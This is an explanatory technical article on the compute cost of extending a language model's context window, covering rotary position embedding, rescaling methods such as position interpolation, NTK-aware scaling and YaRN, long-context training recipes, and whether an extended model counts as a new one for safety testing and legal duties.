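# The compute cost of extending a language model's context window, and whether the extended model counts as new

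## What a context window is and why extending it raises a question of identity

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Both the user's input, including uploads, and the model's own answer count toward this limit. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for programmers, compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text the model learned from.

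Developers can lengthen the context window of a model they have already trained, which is called context extension. They usually adjust how the model encodes each token's position and then train it a little more on long texts. This tends to take much less compute than the original training, and a model that could process only a chapter can then process a whole book. Someone has to decide whether it is still the same model, because documentation, safety tests and legal duties all apply to specific models.

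### Parameters, training and attention

A model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the program combines with a numerical representation of the text. Training sets their values. In pretraining, by far the longest phase, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The parameters store the facts that a model can recite without looking anything up. Anthropic describes this knowledge in its teaching material as a side effect of learning to predict text. Further training applies the same kind of procedure to a pretrained model, using new data.

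A contract pasted into a conversation sits in the context window and influences the model's answers, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and it is gone when the conversation ends. The parameters are a lasting store and the window is a temporary one. Extending the window usually involves changing the parameters, which raises the question of whether the extended model is still the same model.

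Attention is the part of the model that uses the window. A model is a stack of layers, and in each layer attention compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens, then uses the results to set how much information to carry over from each. The number of comparisons therefore grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Each time the model applies attention, a text of 8,192 tokens needs about 34 million comparisons, while a text 16 times as long (131,072 tokens) needs about 8.6 billion, or 256 times as many. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers, and the standard measure of a training run's size is the number of FLOP it takes.

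### Why the long window comes last

Attention compute grows with the square of sequence length, which is the main reason developers pretrain mostly on short sequences. If the total number of training tokens stays fixed, the average token has 16 times as many predecessors to compare with in a 131,072-token sequence as in an 8,192-token one. The rest of the model's work per token doesn't depend on length, so total compute rises by much less than a factor of 16, but the increase would apply across trillions of tokens. Much of the extra compute would also be wasted, since most documents are short and a long sequence would largely consist of unrelated texts joined together.

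So developers do most of the training on short sequences and leave the long ones for the end. *Cracks in the Foundation*, by Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, describes the typical method as changing the position encoding and then continuing pretraining on longer text. The drawback, according to the paper, is that developers must settle the model's architecture long before they find out how well it handles long texts.

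### Windows on offer in late 2026

A context window of a million tokens is now typical of leading models. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the same figures for that model's successor, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for most of the company's recent models and 200,000 for its older ones. The Chinese developer MiniMax offers a million tokens with its M4 model.

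A million tokens is equivalent to several long novels, though companies convert tokens to pages differently. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page. According to Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, Google equates a million tokens with up to 30,000 lines of code or 1,500 pages, or about 667 tokens a page.

A few companies offer much longer windows than this. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a 4-million-token window on December 2. The largest available windows hold 10 million tokens. The startup Refiant launched a model with a window of that size in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026), and Mirendil (2026) gives the same figure for its coding model Fern.

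These are upper limits, and a model may perform poorly long before it reaches them. Anthropic's engineers write that recall gets worse in all models as the window fills, though more gradually in some than in others. A model's effective context length is the length up to which it still does a given task well, and it is often shorter than the advertised window.

The advertised window size also depends partly on the product. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5 a window of 500,000 tokens in its chat application and a million in Claude Code, its programming tool. Google's customers complained in June that the Gemini chat application lost track of conversations long before the promised million, and Simons attributed this to a gap between the model's window and the chat's. A company that raises such a cap from 500,000 to a million may not have changed the model. Context extension means adapting the model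 itself to handle lengths it previously couldn't.

### Models built for long context from the start

Some developers say they gave their models long windows in a different way. Subquadratic uses sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only a selection of positions. In the company's design, compute grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas with full attention it grows with the square of the length. The company says this reduces compute per attention layer by a factor of 23 for a text of 128,000 tokens and 575 for one of 4 million. That makes training on long sequences practical, and Subquadratic says it trains directly on sequences of several million tokens rather than adding sparsity to a model already trained with full attention.

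If a model has been trained on long sequences from the start, it has no short-window predecessor to compare it with, so the question of identity does not arise. It is hard to tell from outside which models were trained this way. Even Subquadratic's description is consistent with a first stage on shorter texts. MiniMax calls the quadratic cost an "inherent flaw" of full attention and credits a sparse design for the million-token window of its M3 model, which at that length needs a twentieth of its predecessor's compute per token. But a developer can also pretrain a sparse model on short sequences and lengthen them later. Mirendil says it pretrained the model underlying Fern "from scratch", which means it didn't start from anyone else's weights, but the sequences could have been of any length.

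### An invented case

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each layer represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. It uses full attention and is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. (MiniMax's M4, by contrast, uses 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion parameters for any one token.) The developer then extends the window to 131,072 tokens by rescaling the position encoding and training on another 10 billion tokens in sequences of that length. The model before this step is the base model, and the model after it is the extended model.

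At Anthropic's estimate of 400 tokens a page, the window has grown from about 20 pages to about 330. The further training used ten billion tokens, which is one part in 1,500 of what the model had already been trained on. The gap is larger when counted in sequences, with about 1.8 billion short ones in pretraining and about 76,000 long ones in the extension phase.

Bertsch and colleagues used a realistic recipe. They pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with context windows of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, then extended each with 10 billion tokens of training at a length of 64,000. They pretrained on 140 billion tokens, far fewer than they would need for a product, because they wanted to compare many architectures.

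There is a decent case that the extended model is not a new model. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the base model, nearly everything it knows comes from the original 15 trillion tokens, and most users would probably not notice a difference on a one-page question. But the extended model can take in a 300-page contract and may find clauses that contradict each other, whereas the contract doesn't fit in the base model's context window.

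### What hangs on the answer

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers to a system card for safety results. A system card is a long document of test results for a named version of a model. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights once internal and outside safety evaluations are finished. In both cases, the tests cover the model as it was when tested. If someone later extends the context window, it isn't obvious whether the results still hold or who should check.

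Most extensions happen inside the company before release. The public never receives the base model and the company tests the extended one, so nobody has to decide whether the two are the same. The question arises when a developer extends a model it has already tested and released. It is harder when the weights are public and another party extends the model, because the original developer may not know about it. EU law calls the original developer the provider and the other party the downstream modifier, and its tests for when the modifier takes on the provider's duties depend partly on compute.

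### Three senses of "same model"

People who disagree about whether an extended model is new are often using "same model" in different senses.

The strictest sense of "same model" is **same weights**, which anyone with both files can check by comparing them number by number. By this standard, the extended model in the invented case is plainly different, since the extension phase can adjust all 8 billion parameters. But the standard is a poor test of whether a change matters. A model also counts as different after one more step of ordinary training that shifts each parameter in the sixth decimal place, and that wouldn't warrant a new system card. Conversely, a developer can rescale the position encoding and skip the further training, which changes what the model does with a long text but leaves every weight as it was.

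**Same behaviour** is closer to what safety testers care about, and two products with the same weights can behave differently. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When those safeguards flag a question, a less capable model normally answers it instead, so a biologist may get quite different replies from the two products. Yet Anthropic reports nearly equal scores on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

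Whether two models behave the same can depend on the task and the length of text used to test them. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 models on the same data, and the models scored very close together on standard short benchmarks before extension. After all of them went through the same extension, their scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at a length of 32,000 tokens. The short-benchmark scores accounted for only about 17% of that variation. In the invented case, a claim that the extended model "behaves the same as the base model" must therefore specify a length and a task.

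The base and extended models may also be the **same legal object**, meaning that a law or contract treats them as one thing, with one party answerable for it. Whether it does is mostly a matter of decision. A house keeps its entry in the land register when the owner adds a floor, even though the building has changed and the old fire inspection may no longer be reliable. Lawmakers could likewise count the base and extended models as two versions of one model or as separate models, each with its own paperwork, and they could make the answer depend on who did the extending. Comparing weights or benchmark scores can't settle this without a rule for which differences count.

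## How position rescaling stretches a trained model's window

Attention alone captures little about word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same tokens, so a model also needs information about each token's position. Most current open models get it from rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE is a large part of why a model trained on short texts breaks down on long ones, and developers adjust it to extend the window.

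### Position as an angle

In each layer, the model multiplies its representation of a token by trained matrices to produce several lists of numbers, including a query and a key. To measure how relevant an earlier token is to the current one, it multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get an attention score. A function called softmax then turns the scores of all available tokens into shares that add up to one. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. The hypothetical model from the previous section, with a width of 4,096, could have 32 heads with 128 numbers in each query and key.

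RoPE takes those 128 numbers two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It rotates the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a head with d numbers and a pair with index i, counting from 0 to d/2 − 1, the rule is:

angle = position × base^(−2i/d)

The developer picks the RoPE base, a constant set to 10,000 in the original design. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

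With this rule, a score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where in the text they stand. Suppose a pair in the query has length Q and points in direction α, while the matching pair in the key has length K and points in direction β. Their contribution to the score is Q × K × cos(α − β). Now put the query at position m and the key at position n, and write θ for the pair's angle per token. The rotation moves the two directions to α + mθ and β + nθ, so the contribution becomes:

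Q × K × cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

Each term depends on the positions m and n only through the distance m − n. The head's score is the sum of 64 such terms, so the same query and key ten tokens apart get the same score on the first page of a book as on the last.

The model's weights determine the lengths and directions of the arrows, and then a fixed formula rotates them by angles that are not trained. A developer can therefore replace the formula without changing the weights.

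### Why long texts produce unfamiliar angles

A pair completes a full turn after 2π/θ tokens, which is called its wavelength. With a RoPE base of 10,000 and 128 numbers per head, the wavelength is about 6 tokens for the fastest pair and about 54,000 for the slowest. If the developer trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, the fastest pair turns about 1,300 times in each text and passes through every angle repeatedly, while the slowest turns only 54 degrees. A text of 32,768 tokens would turn the slowest pair to 217 degrees, and training never adjusted the weights for its angles between 54 and 217 degrees.

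Many pairs can be in this position. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has a trained window of 8,192 tokens and a RoPE base of 500,000, 29 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn during pretraining, as Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, calculated. With the same base and a text of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes about 5,215 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one, according to Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*

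Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, found that a model given too long a text does much worse than if it just ignored the distant part. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On books, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.2 at its trained length of 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096, which is comparable to an untrained model. It got a question at position 3,000 wrong even when the answer was only 100 tokens earlier.

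"Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation" argues that an attention score, as a sum of many waves, can stay small over the trained distances and become enormous just outside them. In the paper's example, a sum fitted to random points at distances from 0 to 2,048 stayed roughly between −1 and 1 over that range but exceeded 8,000 beyond it. A score that large would outweigh the scores of all other tokens in the softmax.

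Long texts also cause a milder problem, which changing the angles does not address. As the number of tokens grows, softmax spreads attention over more of them, so the relevant token gets a smaller share.

Further training on long texts without changing the position formula extends the context window slowly. Chen and colleagues trained a model this way for more than 10,000 steps, and its effective context length on a simple retrieval task rose from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

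### Dividing every position by the same factor

The simplest form of position rescaling, called position interpolation, divides each token's position by a scale factor so that the positions in a longer text fit within the original window. Chen and colleagues published it in June 2023, and a blogger called kaiokendev arrived at the same idea at about the same time. The scale factor, s, is the new window length divided by the old one. When the window grows from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, s is 4, and the token at position 8,000 gets the angles that belonged to position 2,000. The next token gets the angles of position 2,000.25. No fractional positions occurred in training, but the formula accepts them, and cosines change smoothly between whole numbers.

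Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how far a score can deviate between two neighbouring whole positions, about 600 times smaller than the corresponding limit for distances outside the trained range. Both limits are worst cases, so measurements are a better guide to typical errors than the ratio is. With no further training, the interpolated LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384, much better than the unmodified model but still well above 7.2. After 200 steps of further training, the figures were 7.12 and 7.05.

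Position interpolation slows the rotation of every pair, including the fast pairs that help a model tell neighbouring tokens apart. When s is 4, adjacent tokens differ by 14 degrees in pair 0 instead of 57. This seems to hurt performance on short texts. LLaMA 7B's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, fell from 76.1 to 64.7 after interpolation and further training extended its window to 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ depends on close attention to word order.

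### Raising the RoPE base

A larger RoPE base slows the rotation of some pairs more than others. Pair 0 is unaffected because its exponent is zero, and the effect grows with the pair's index. In June 2023 a Reddit user named bloc97 proposed a rule for how far to raise the base. The rule is called NTK-aware scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory that predicts networks have trouble learning fine detail from inputs without high-frequency components.

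Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the derivation. The slowest pair should slow down by exactly the factor s, as it does under position interpolation. Its index is d/2 − 1, so its angle per token is base^(−(d−2)/d), and the new base has to satisfy:

new base^((d−2)/d) = s × old base^((d−2)/d)

Solving this gives new base = old base × s^(d/(d−2)). For a fourfold extension with 128 numbers per head, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. Each pair i between the two extremes slows down by a factor of s^(2i/(d−2)), which is between 1 and s.

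Under that formula, every slow pair except the last slows down by a factor of less than s, so at the end of the new window these pairs still exceed the range they covered in training. Peng and colleagues write that in practice one has to set s higher than the desired extension and find the best value by trial.

Others chose a large base directly instead of calculating it with the NTK-aware formula, a method called adjusted base frequency. Meta's Code Llama used a base of 1 million. According to Li and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues argued for the same step on different grounds, because RoPE tends to weaken attention between distant tokens and a larger base reduces this effect. When Li and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, they raised the base from 500,000 to 10 million, following the recipe for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The NTK-aware formula would have given about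 4.1 million.

### Treating pairs by wavelength

YaRN, short for "yet another RoPE extension method", is Peng and colleagues' own proposal. It sorts the pairs by r, the number of full turns each one makes within the trained window. A pair with more than 32 turns keeps its speed. A pair with less than one turn slows down by the full factor s, as in position interpolation. Between these limits the method mixes the two:

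new speed = old speed × (γ + (1 − γ)/s), where γ = (r − 1)/31

Peng and colleagues found the limits of 1 and 32 by experiment on Llama models and recommend tuning them for other models. They reason that a pair that makes many turns can only convey relative distance, and that slowing it would blur the order of nearby tokens. A pair that never completes a turn has a different angle at each distance from the first token, so the network can use the angle as an absolute position. Positions beyond the trained window would produce angles the network was not trained on.

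YaRN also deals with the thinning of attention. It multiplies every attention score by (0.1 × ln s + 1)², or about 1.30 when s is 4. Scaling up the scores makes the softmax more selective, so a relevant token keeps more of its share. The formula was fitted to measurements on LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters without fine-tuning, and it also worked fairly well for Llama 2. This adjustment, usually called attention temperature, adds no computation at run time because the program can build the multiplier into the rotations it computes in advance.

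In 2024 Ding and colleagues replaced such hand-made rules with a search. Their method, LongRoPE, uses perplexity to find a separate slowdown factor for each pair, and they reported windows beyond 2 million tokens. Shang and colleagues followed with LongRoPE2 in 2025. Scoring the candidates in such a search requires running the model on sample texts, which takes compute but doesn't train the model or change its weights.

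### A fourfold extension in numbers

The table shows how much each method slows down a fast, a medium-speed and a slow pair when the trained window is extended from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. The example uses a head with 128 numbers and a RoPE base of 10,000.

| | Fast pair (i = 0) | Middle pair (i = 32) | Slow pair (i = 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per full turn before rescaling | 6.3 | 628 | 19,869 |
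| Full turns in 8,192 tokens | 1,304 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Slowdown, position interpolation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slowdown, RoPE base raised to 40,900 | 1 | 2.02 | 3.43 |
| Slowdown, YaRN | 1 | 1.85 | 4 |

In training, the slow pair never turned more than 148 degrees. Without rescaling, it would turn 594 degrees by the end of the new window, passing through every angle it never reached in training. Position interpolation and YaRN both bring the maximum back to 148 degrees. The larger base brings it down to 173 degrees, still 25 more than in training.

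The fast pair does not have this problem, because it rotated through every angle many times during training. Position interpolation slows its rotation anyway, which cuts the angle between neighbouring tokens from 57 degrees to 14. The other two methods do not change its speed.

### Fixed and dynamic factors

A developer can set s once, for the longest text the model should handle, or let the program recompute it for each text. Under the second option, which Peng and colleagues call dynamic scaling, s is the current length divided by the trained window, and never less than 1. A one-page question therefore keeps the original angles. With s fixed at 4, the same question gets rescaled angles even though it fits in the trained window.

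*Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Nvidia, that combines a dynamic factor with a different way of squeezing positions. It keeps the original angles between tokens up to 2,048 positions apart. For more distant tokens, it assigns one position to each group of consecutive tokens, using the smallest group size that fits the text into the trained window. A Qwen3 model with a window of 32,768 tokens needs groups of four for a text of 131,072 tokens. Below 32,768 tokens, the group size is one and the method reduces to ordinary attention. The method requires no training, but the model reads long prompts at 83% to 88% of the speed it reaches with FlashAttention-3, a standard fast implementation of attention.

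### How well rescaling works without training

People who run open models often extend the window without further training, and Tang and colleagues call this the dominant way of using such models on long inputs. The evidence on whether it works is mixed.

The most pessimistic findings come from *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Sakana AI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models with half a billion parameters and tested them at twice the trained length. They used three variants of a task that involves retrieving items hidden in a long text, with 500 trials per variant. Position interpolation succeeded in none of the trials. NTK-aware scaling succeeded in 17% to 21% of trials, depending on the variant, and YaRN in 18%, 0.5% and 15%.

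YaRN's perplexity stayed flat on the same long texts, but flat perplexity doesn't show that a model can use the whole text. Gelberg and colleagues compared YaRN with a model that received only the last part of the text, cut to the length used in training, and the two behaved almost alike. Both predicted the next token well, since recent text is usually enough for that, but neither could retrieve information from far back.

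They argue that some damage is unavoidable. Slow pairs must slow down by at least a factor of s to stay within their trained range. Attention heads that match tokens by meaning rely mostly on these pairs, so slowing them shifts the heads' attention, and the shift is largest between distant tokens. Heads that work by position, such as those that attend to the previous token, rely on fast pairs and change little.

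We can infer the direction of the effect from this argument, but not its size, and larger models appear to be affected much less. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, used YaRN to extend Llama-3-8B's window eightfold, from 8K to 64K tokens, without changing its weights. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks, the base model scored 82.4 at 8K. The rescaled model declined moderately, to 71.1 at 16K and 66.8 at 32K, but scored only 12.8 at 64K.

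Tang and colleagues found that the choice of method also matters. They extended Qwen3 models from 32K to 128K without training and averaged RULER scores over six lengths. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.1 unmodified, 78.5 with YaRN, 83.5 with dynamic NTK-aware scaling and 86.7 with Jet-Long. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, YaRN lowered the average from 60.9 to 53.0, while dynamic scaling raised it to 69.1. Four of the six lengths fit into the original window, where YaRN's fixed scaling factor brings no benefit, so short texts probably explain part of its poor result on the small model.

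A third set of results is weak evidence against YaRN, because the model could barely do the task at any length. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026), adding YaRN only when running the model raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 20.7% to 21.2% on three-step reasoning over texts of 16K to 128K tokens. But the model scored only 23% on texts of up to 8K, well inside its window, so there was little ability for YaRN to carry over to longer texts.

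Rescaling can work without training. An 8-billion-parameter model can apparently double or quadruple its window this way and still retrieve most of the target information. Without training, though, rescaling fails for small models on retrieval and for large extension factors.

### Newer methods, and what each of them trains

Gelberg and colleagues' remedy, DroPE, removes the position embeddings altogether once pretraining is nearly complete. The network can still recover the order of tokens because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Models trained without position embeddings from the start learn more slowly, so Gelberg and colleagues keep RoPE for most of pretraining. After removing it, they train the model for a while at its original context length, a step they call recalibration.

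Gelberg and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model with RoPE for 14 billion tokens and without it for the last 2 billion. At twice the trained length, the model succeeded in 28%, 42% and 23% of trials on three variants of a retrieval task, better than every rescaling method on each variant. They also converted Llama 2 7B, using 20 billion tokens of recalibration. It averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 21.9 for NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 for YaRN without training. They call this zero-shot extension, meaning that the model trains on no long texts, but it still needs training that changes the weights.

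CoPE is less drastic and reduces rotation only in the slowest pairs. Li and colleagues argue that these pairs produce the unfamiliar angles and also become less able, as distance grows, to score tokens of similar meaning above random ones. Setting their speeds abruptly to zero, known as hard clipping, produces ripples in the attention scores at long distances. CoPE instead lowers the speeds along a smooth curve that reaches zero at the last pair. By default, the curve covers the slowest 20 of 64 pairs.

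Li and colleagues tested CoPE on Llama-3-8B, extended to 64K with about 20 billion tokens of further training. On HELMET, the set of long-text tasks that Bertsch and colleagues also used, the average score at 64K was 58.7 with CoPE, 52.9 with ordinary RoPE and 50.7 with hard clipping. At 256K, where they added YaRN without more training, CoPE scored 28.5 and RoPE 14.4. Most of the gain at 64K came from summarisation, where RoPE did very badly, scoring 11.1 against CoPE's 30.9. The two were equal on simple retrieval. All three models went through the same further training, so the experiment doesn't show how soft clipping would affect a model whose weights stay fixed.

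AdaRoPE is based on the observation that attention heads do different jobs. Rescaling helps heads that attend to the whole text but not those that attend only to the previous token. Wang and colleagues therefore give each head, or small group of heads, its own rotation speeds, and each head its own attention temperature. They start with YaRN's values and adjust them by training on 100 long samples while the model's original weights stay frozen. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the RULER score at 64K from 12.8 to 51.9, and the score at 8K recovered from 75.8 to 82.1, almost the base model's level. The method adds 10,000 to 50,000 trainable parameters, about one for every 100,000 the model already has.

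Randomized YaRN keeps YaRN's formula but changes the training. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned on short texts but gave the tokens positions drawn at random from a much longer range, in ascending order. An 8K text could have its first token at position 5 and its last near 24,000. The model is trained on the angles of long texts while the sequences stay short, which also avoids most of the compute that attention requires on long ones. The range grows with each pass through the data. Without this gradual increase, the average score on a test of recall from long conversations fell from 72.7 to 66.5.

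On the three-step reasoning task, Qwen2.5-7B reached 83.9% at 128K after this training, compared with 67.2% after ordinary fine-tuning with YaRN. The gain was much smaller on LongBench v2, which uses real documents, where the model averaged 41.2% compared with 39.7%. Mehta and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small additional matrices in place of the full weights. They also trained separately for each benchmark on a few thousand examples or fewer, so the results are evidence more about learning a particular task at greater lengths than about extending a general-purpose model.

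### Same weights, different function

A model that has only been rescaled passes the test of same weights. In the invented case, a sixteenfold extension, the developer can apply the NTK-aware rule by changing the RoPE base from 10,000 to about 167,000. The base and extended models then differ only in that number. Because this requires no training, the compute share of the extension (its training compute divided by that of the base model) is zero.

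Rescaling can still change the model's output a lot. Dividing positions by four cut LLaMA 7B's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from above 1,000, which is effectively noise, to 16, which is mediocre for a language model. Other changes to the formula also have large effects. Wu and colleagues strengthened, weakened or froze the fast pairs in selected heads, without any training, and accuracy on one task rose by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and up to 25 for Llama-3.1-8B. Those figures overstate the method's benefit because they are the best of several settings tried on the same examples. Even with this advantage, about 64% of the 49 task settings improved for each model.

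The rescaled model may also behave differently on short texts, depending on whether the scaling factor is fixed or dynamic. A fixed YaRN factor lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 82.4 to 75.8 on RULER at 8K, a length the base model already handled, and from 64.8 to 62.5 on a set of ordinary short benchmarks. With a dynamic factor, the model computes the same function as before on every text that fits into the old window, so a tester who used only short prompts could not distinguish it from the original, even though it can read texts four times as long.

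AdaRoPE makes even the comparison of weights ambiguous. It leaves every original weight unchanged, but the extended model needs a few tens of thousands of additional numbers, learned in a very small training job. One could reasonably call the result the same weights with new settings or a new set of weights.

Rescaling alone leaves the weights unchanged, so restoring the old RoPE base recovers the original model exactly. After an extension phase has adapted the weights to the new angles, restoring the old base would probably give a model that works worse than either the original or the extended one.

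## How much further training an extension takes

Most developers follow position rescaling with an extension phase, in which the model trains on long sequences until its weights adapt to the new angles. Published budgets range from under a billion tokens to about 800 billion, and higher where developers combine the extension with other training. The budget depends partly on how strictly developers test the result and partly on what other work they do in the same phase.

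### What happens in an extension phase

The training task is the same as in pretraining, but the data is different. Long documents are fairly rare, so developers select them or use them more often than they naturally occur (upsampling). In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024), Fu, Panda and colleagues worked with an open imitation of LLaMA's training data in which about 30% of the documents were longer than 4K tokens. They raised that share to about 70% within each source (web pages, books, code and so on) while keeping each source's share of the total fixed. Adding more books instead made the model worse at predicting code, and adding more code made it worse at predicting books.

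In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) counted how much public text comes in documents of at least 64K tokens. Code repositories supplied 99 billion tokens, after the researchers joined each repository's files into one document. Books supplied 33 billion and a large web crawl 15 billion. An equal mix of books and repositories gave the best average score on long-context tasks.

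Short texts stay in the mix because a model trained only on long ones gets worse at short tasks. Gao and colleagues varied the proportions in runs of 5 billion tokens and settled on 60% long and 40% short. Scores on short tasks fell steadily as the long share rose. Training on long data alone also lowered scores on long tasks, although perplexity on books kept improving. The quality of the short data also matters. Llama-3-8B scored 44.7 on a set of grade-school maths problems before extension, 46.6 after extension with a carefully chosen short mix, and 39.4 when the short part consisted entirely of educational web pages.

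To fill a training sequence, developers join documents end to end, and many then block attention between unrelated documents. Meta found that this blocking made little difference in ordinary pretraining but was important on very long sequences (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). With this blocking, a 64K sequence of short articles gives the model no practice at attending over long distances. The reported sequence length is therefore an upper limit on the distances the model trained on.

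Many developers raise the context length in stages, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Breaking the Stage Barrier*, Lian, Chen and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B from 4K to 128K with 6 billion tokens. Training in three stages averaged 81.4 on retrieval tests, and training in one stage averaged 79.5. The three-stage result depended on carefully tuning how the tokens were split between stages, since an even split scored only 67.8. Their own single-stage method, which gives each attention head a different RoPE base, scored highest, at 86.8.

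Xu, Ping and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) found in *From 128K to 4M* that extending the window in one step worked better than in two. A model extended directly from 128K to a million tokens scored 80.2 on RULER, while one that stopped at 512K on the way scored 77.5 with the same number of training tokens. This may not conflict with Lian and colleagues' result, because they extended the window 32-fold by raising the RoPE base, whereas Xu and colleagues extended it eightfold with YaRN.

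The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is usually much lower during extension than in pretraining. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B with a peak rate of 0.0003, while Gao and colleagues extended the same model with a peak of 0.00001, thirty times lower, and reduced it further during each stage. But some developers return to the full pretraining rate, so two extensions that use the same number of tokens can change a model by very different amounts.

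The last stage is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on sample requests and answers. Most of these are short, even for long-context models. Gao and colleagues used about a billion tokens of conversations that averaged 1,200 tokens each. When synthetic long examples made up 1% of the data, the average score on long tasks fell from 55.7 to 54.1, and at 50% it fell to 43.3. Meta included some long examples, which averaged 38,000 tokens each and made up 0.11% of the examples but about 5% of the tokens. A developer who wants an assistant has to do instruction tuning anyway, so it makes little sense to count it as part of the compute needed for a longer window.

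### Recipes that use a few billion tokens

The early papers report training length in steps, which can be converted to tokens using the batch size. Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B to a window of 32,768 tokens by training for 1,000 steps on 128 sequences at a time. That is 4.2 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the trillion Meta used to pretrain the model. On a test that hides a five-digit number in filler text, the model covered the whole new window after only 200 steps.

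However, Chen and colleagues used a lenient threshold, counting a distance as covered if the model found the number in at least 20% of attempts. The measured window of the 32K model also dropped to 18,432 tokens at step 600 before recovering.

Peng and colleagues needed less training to extend Llama 2's context window to 128K tokens. They trained the model for 400 steps on 64K-token sequences, then doubled the scale factor and trained for 200 more steps at the same length. This took about 2.5 billion tokens in total, or 0.13% of the two trillion used to pretrain Llama 2.

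Both papers relied heavily on perplexity, which can look fine in a model that makes no use of distant text. Fu and colleagues therefore used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to repeat a sentence hidden somewhere in a long document. A Mistral model extended to 128K with YaRN scored 57.4%. Fu and colleagues suspected that pretraining had already taught models most of what they need for retrieval, and that a small amount of the right data would be enough to extend it. They trained Llama 2 7B on sequences of 80K tokens and tested it at lengths up to 128K:

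| Training tokens | 0.1 billion | 0.3 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion | 5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle accuracy | 37.8% | 59.0% | 81.1% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.1% on the same test. The run with 5 billion tokens took five days on eight A100 chips, which a university group can afford. With 10 billion tokens the model got worse between 80K and 128K, and Fu and colleagues suspect it had begun to overfit to its training length. The choice of data mattered as much as the amount. A model trained without upsampling had almost the same prediction error but was much worse at finding the sentence.

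This experiment is the main support for the idea that extension takes only a few billion tokens. Gao and colleagues repeated the recipe on Llama-3-8B, and the resulting model got a perfect needle score. Meta's own long-context models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, did too, so the needle test did not distinguish the three. But Gao's model did poorly on harder tasks. When it had to pick out the most relevant passages from a long list and rank them, it scored 23.1, while Meta's models scored 37.0 and 49.2.

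Gao and colleagues built their own model, ProLong, from a version of Llama-3-8B with an 8K window, training it on 20 billion tokens at 64K and then another 20 billion at 512K. On HELMET at 128K it averaged 49.4, compared with 46.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on several kinds of long task tended to rise throughout the 40 billion tokens. Scores on short tasks dropped at the start and again at the switch to 512K, but recovered both times. The first 20 billion tokens took 2,200 H100-hours and the second took 12,200, so the number of tokens alone is a poor measure of the compute used.

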